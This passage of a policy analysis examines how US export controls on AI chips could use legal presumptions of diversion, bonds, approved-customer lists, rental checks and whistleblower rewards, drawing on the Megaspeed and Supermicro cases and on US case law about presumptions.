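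BIS can already withhold AI chips from a company on fairly thin evidence. Its regulations let an interagency committee add a company to its Entity List on "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens American interests, with no hearing beforehand. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed this way on November 23, 2026, along with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba with business ties to Megaspeed. No court had found that any of Megaspeed's chips were missing.

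The listing came 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, so it withheld fewer new chips than it would have in 2024. A presumption with fixed deadlines would be faster, because BIS could stop deliveries when the owner missed the deadline, without first building a case.

A cutoff deters a company that plans to keep buying, but does little to deter a shell company that places one large order and disappears. Possible remedies are delivering in batches and requiring a bond, which CBP can already demand from UFLPA importers.

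A smuggler expects to lose money if the bond exceeds *m* / *q* of the order's value, where *m* is the smuggler's premium as a share of that value and *q* is the chance that the bond is forfeited after a diversion. If smuggled servers sold for 50% above list price and the bond were forfeited only when investigators discovered the scheme, which they did 25% of the time, the bond would have to be more than twice the value of the order. If the bond were instead forfeited automatically when the owner failed to produce the chips, and this happened in 90% of diversions, a bond of 56% of the order's value would be enough.

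For the earlier order of 500 servers worth $200 million, the bond would be $111 million. If a surety company charged 2% a year, an honest buyer would pay about $2.2 million annually, or 1% of the order. The 2% fee is an assumption, and an insurer might refuse a year-old firm or ask for cash as security. No current chip rule seems to require a bond.

### Gains, and costs to buyers and allies

Epoch AI's median estimates imply that smugglers moved roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. A rule that halved that flow would deny China about 250,000 a year. The net loss to China would be smaller, because some buyers would switch to Huawei's chips, lawful H200s or rented machines abroad. A rule that only made smuggling harder would make renting more attractive.

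The cost of delay was modest in the earlier example, but it fell mostly on lawful buyers. There is also a diplomatic drawback. CSIS compares tracking chips with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying partly because of American control over its software. It also cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which would have given the US government access to encrypted communications and helped foreign competitors sell themselves as more trustworthy. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied.

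These comparisons have some force, though a signed reply reveals far less than a government key to private messages would. The AI Diffusion Rule is a closer precedent. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries that had accepted American controls against China might reconsider once the controls applied to them. Ken Glueck of Oracle, quoted in the Lexington Institute's *Commerce AI Diffusion Export Rule*, said the rule would shrink the global market for American chip firms by 80%. Oracle had an obvious interest in opposing the rule, which limited how many chips whole countries could buy. Asking an owner to account for chips it has already bought is a much smaller demand.

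The same dispute returned in 2026. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) described BIS's sixth draft, a 129-page document that would have required foreign buyers to get licenses from the American government. Industry called it overly restrictive, and it conflicted with the president's willingness to export chips. The November rule was much narrower and added five countries to the license requirement.

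A presumption of diversion that applied only to named countries would invite the objection that Washington treats their companies as smugglers. Allies would more readily accept one that applied to missing chips everywhere, including in Germany and Japan, and most chip owners would never have to rebut it.

### Four ways to write the rule

The comparison below covers a presumption at licensing, a presumption that the seller knew, a presumption about missing chips, and a list of approved customers. The standards and sanctions are suggestions, though BIS already uses parts of the licensing and customer-list designs.

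| Design | Basic fact | Who must rebut | Standard of proof | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing presumption | Large order from a higher-risk country by a buyer without a record | The seller, with the buyer's evidence | Enough to satisfy BIS | No license |
| Knowledge presumption | Proven diversion after a red flag that the seller left unresolved | The seller | Evidence of a genuine inquiry; BIS must still persuade the judge | Fine, or loss of export privileges |
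| Missing-chip presumption | A registered chip stays silent and the owner does not produce it after notice | The registered owner | More likely than not, by signed reply or inspection | No new deliveries; forfeited bond |
| Approved-customer list | The buyer is not on the list | The buyer, before any sale | Published criteria | License needed for each sale |

A licensing presumption would have made the most difference in the Megaspeed case. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, but Nvidia could lawfully keep selling to it until mid-2025 if Megaspeed had no Chinese parent. With a license requirement and a presumption of diversion, BIS could have refused new shipments as soon as it had doubts, and Megaspeed would have had to dispel those doubts.

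In the Supermicro case, a license application would at least have interrupted the alleged rush of deliveries in April and May 2025. It might not have stopped the deliveries permanently, because the application file would have included Company-1's false leases.

The harm falls entirely on the honest cloud firm, which has no record because it is new. BIS can refuse it a license without proving anything about it. The design is much like the November rule for Malaysia and Singapore, with refusal as the default.

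A knowledge presumption is the design closest to the Atlantic Council's proposal, and it would help least in both cases. BIS would first have to prove that chips reached China, which is the hardest fact to prove about Megaspeed's 50,000 uncataloged chips.

A presumption of diversion might succeed against Supermicro. The company could answer that it had a compliance program, that it reviewed export transactions in 2024, and that the buyer deceived its auditors. BIS would reply that a co-founder on the board allegedly arranged the deception, and that courts generally attribute to a company what its senior people know while acting for it. But BIS would then have to prove what the co-founder knew, and if it could do that, it would not need the presumption.

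The cloud firm would never appear in such a case, but the rule would still hurt it. The firm is new, which is itself a red flag, so a cautious server maker would charge it more or decline its order.

Under a missing-chip presumption, Company-1 in the Supermicro case would first have had to account for the servers it bought in 2024. If most of them had already gone to China, as prosecutors allege, the company could not have produced them, and BIS could have blocked the $510 million of sales in spring 2025.

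Under a presumption of diversion, Megaspeed would have had to account for all 136,000 chips. It now seems to accept that it should. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance. Signed replies would avoid the question of how far to trust a census that the suspect pays for. But if every chip turned up and Chinese customers were renting them, the presumption would not address the rentals.

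The cloud firm with 500 servers would answer automatically once the servers were running. If its power connection were three months late, it would need an extension, or an inspector could check the crates in two or three days. Only this design lets an honest newcomer clear itself with evidence it already has.

BIS has had a version of an approved-customer list since October 2024, when it opened its validated end-user program to data centers. Once a center is approved as meeting strict security conditions, American exporters can ship to it under a general authorization, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia's white list in Asia is a private equivalent.

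A front company could get on the list and then face less scrutiny. Company-1 was one of Supermicro's larger customers and had passed audits with the help of friendly or absent auditors. Megaspeed had been in business for years and bought on a scale that only a few companies could match. Either might have qualified before 2025. The list is therefore only as reliable as its procedure for removing companies, and the quickest trigger for removal would be a company's failure to produce its chips for inspection.

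The cloud firm would struggle to get on the list, and more than half of Nvidia's earlier Asian customers failed its first review. An allowance for small purchases would let the firm start buying. A proposal at rebuilding.tech would have cut the Diffusion Rule's allowance for less trusted countries from 1,700 H100-equivalents a year per firm to 200, with more available on further conditions. Two hundred chips fill 25 servers, worth about $10 million. A smuggler who wanted 4,000 chips would have needed three front companies under the old limit and 20 under the proposed one. Setting up 20 is possible, but it leaves more records and involves more people who might talk.

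### What the law allows

The constitutional standard for presumptions in civil cases is low. In *Mobile, Jackson & Kansas City Railroad v. Turnipseed* (1910), the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law that presumed a railroad was negligent when its trains injured someone. The Court required only "some rational connection" between the fact proved and the fact presumed. An owner's failure to produce a chip after notice is rationally connected to diversion. A presumption based only on a company being new and Malaysian would be easier to challenge.

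Criminal law is stricter about presumptions. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court struck down a statutory provision that let a jury infer, from a person's possession of marijuana, that he knew it was illegally imported. The Court held that Congress had no good basis for thinking that most possessors knew where their marijuana came from. A year later, *Turner v. United States* accepted the same inference for heroin, since virtually all heroin in the country came from abroad, but rejected it for cocaine, since some came from domestic sources.

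The parallel for chips is fairly close. If BIS has never licensed a model for China, a unit running in Shenzhen is like the heroin, because it can hardly have arrived lawfully. A silent chip in Johor is more like the marijuana, because its silence is some evidence about the chip but much weaker evidence of what the seller in California knew a year earlier.

Prosecutors cannot shift the burden of persuasion to the defendant, even when the link is strong. *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) and *Francis v. Franklin* (1985) bar a judge from telling jurors that they must presume an element of the crime unless the defendant disproves it, and willfulness is an element of a criminal export case. Prosecutors could not use the knowledge presumption against Liaw at his trial, but they could still offer the missing chips as evidence and let the jury draw its own conclusion.

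BIS also faces a limit on shifting the burden of proof in its own civil cases. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allows civil penalties only after a hearing under the Administrative Procedure Act. That law puts the burden of proof on the party that proposes an order, unless a statute provides otherwise. In *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court held that "burden of proof" here means the burden of persuasion, and struck down a Labor Department rule that let benefit claimants win when the evidence was evenly balanced.

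BIS could therefore probably make an owner produce evidence about a missing chip, but it could not by regulation make the owner lose a penalty case when the evidence is evenly balanced. Congress could, as it did for imports in the UFLPA. This limit does not apply to licensing decisions or halts to future deliveries, because neither penalizes a past violation.

The 2018 Act gives BIS wide powers over future sales. BIS can require licenses, attach conditions to them, demand information and compliance measures, and list dangerous end users. It could therefore adopt the licensing presumption or the customer list by rule, and probably also a missing-chip rule whose only penalty was a halt to new deliveries. Congress would have to authorize automatic fines. It is less clear whether BIS could make a buyer forfeit a bond without a hearing, though it might present the bond as a license condition that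 the buyer had accepted.

The Act also exempts BIS's export control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its ordinary standards of judicial review. The court that set aside CBP's Finding against Kingtom for thin reasoning would have much less room to do the same to a BIS rule, so the quality of the agency's own analysis matters more. But BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

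### When the chip stays and the user changes

A presumption about missing chips does not affect a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data center, because no chips go missing and every chip responds to checks on time.

Renting remote access to supercomputers was mostly lawful until November 2026 under BIS's 2009 opinion, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule narrows that position but does not abandon it, because BIS controls the hardware and not the renting. According to Morrison Foerster, the control also applies to American items built into foreign-made machines, however small a part they are.

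The threshold, about 760 H100s, applies to one data center or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company that wanted 4,000 H100s could rent 700 from each of six unconnected operators and stay under the limit at each. It could not easily train one large model across six sites, but it could run finished models for its customers or train smaller ones.

A presumption could help here if it rested on a different basic fact. BIS could presume that a large renter is Chinese-owned when the operator cannot identify the renter's ultimate parent. The operator could rebut this with company registers and bank records, similar to the checks banks run on their customers. Limiting the rule to renters of, say, more than 100 H100s would exempt students and small firms. The suspended affiliates rule works on the same principle.

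Smugglers could still evade the controls, because a real company in Singapore could rent the chips and pass the access on to a customer in Beijing. To catch this, the operator would have to examine payments and patterns of use, but it earns money by not looking too closely. Distributors have the same conflict of interest, although a rental lasts for years and an auditor can compare bills with bank transfers throughout.

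Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) describes a June 2026 bill from Moolenaar and the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer. The bill would require American cloud companies to check whether certain foreign entities are using data centers in the United States to train AI models. It would cover Amazon's machines in Virginia but not a Malaysian firm's machines in Johor, so it complements the November rule.

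Any such rule also has to address chips that operators already have. In its May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries of Chinese companies, BIS told bona fide data center operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips (summarized in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg 2026). The November rule partly withdrew that assurance by giving operators with significant Chinese-owned customers 90 days to get a license. A presumption that treated their past rentals as diversion would penalize business that BIS had for years said was outside its rules.

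### Rewards, lawsuits and inspectors

The case for a presumption also depends on whether the government could enforce the controls as well by finding better evidence. CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, does. The commission has paid them more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Because each gets 10% to 30% of the penalty, CNAS calculates that their reports supported between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. A bipartisan Senate bill from April 2025 would create a similar program for export controls.

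Large smuggling schemes are vulnerable to informers because they need many people. The alleged plan for staging Company-1's dummy servers called for about 100 workers. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 63%. At 2% each, it would be 87%. If the penalty were twice the $510 million value of the servers, or about $1 billion, the informer would receive a reward of at least $100 million. An informer can also testify about what a seller knew, which cannot be inferred from a missing chip.

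Whistleblower rewards have gaps that a presumption would not have. They depend on a defendant who can pay, so they work against Supermicro but hardly at all against a shell company in Hong Kong. Workers in a Southeast Asian warehouse may not know the program exists, or may fear losing their jobs or worse. A small scheme run by two people who trust each other may never produce an informer.

CNAS also proposes lawsuits in which a private person sues a violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. A rival server maker might notice an implausible order before BIS did. But it might also sue to harass a competitor, so courts would need to dismiss weak cases early. The threat of such suits would give sellers the same reason to avoid new customers as a knowledge presumption would.

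More inspectors would help under every design. CNAS supported the White House's request to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million in fiscal 2026. Congress approved a 23% increase, which on that base comes to about $235 million, or $78 million less than the request. Just $10 million of that shortfall would pay for 1,000 site visits at $10,000 each. CSIS would rather fund staff, including officers posted to transit hubs such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, than requirements built into the hardware.

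The two approaches complement each other. Inspectors can decide where to go by seeing which chips aren't reporting, and the owners of those chips need an inspection to show that they haven't been diverted. If BIS adopted a missing-chip presumption without hiring enough inspectors, an honest operator with a secure, disconnected data center could lose its next delivery because nobody had inspected it.
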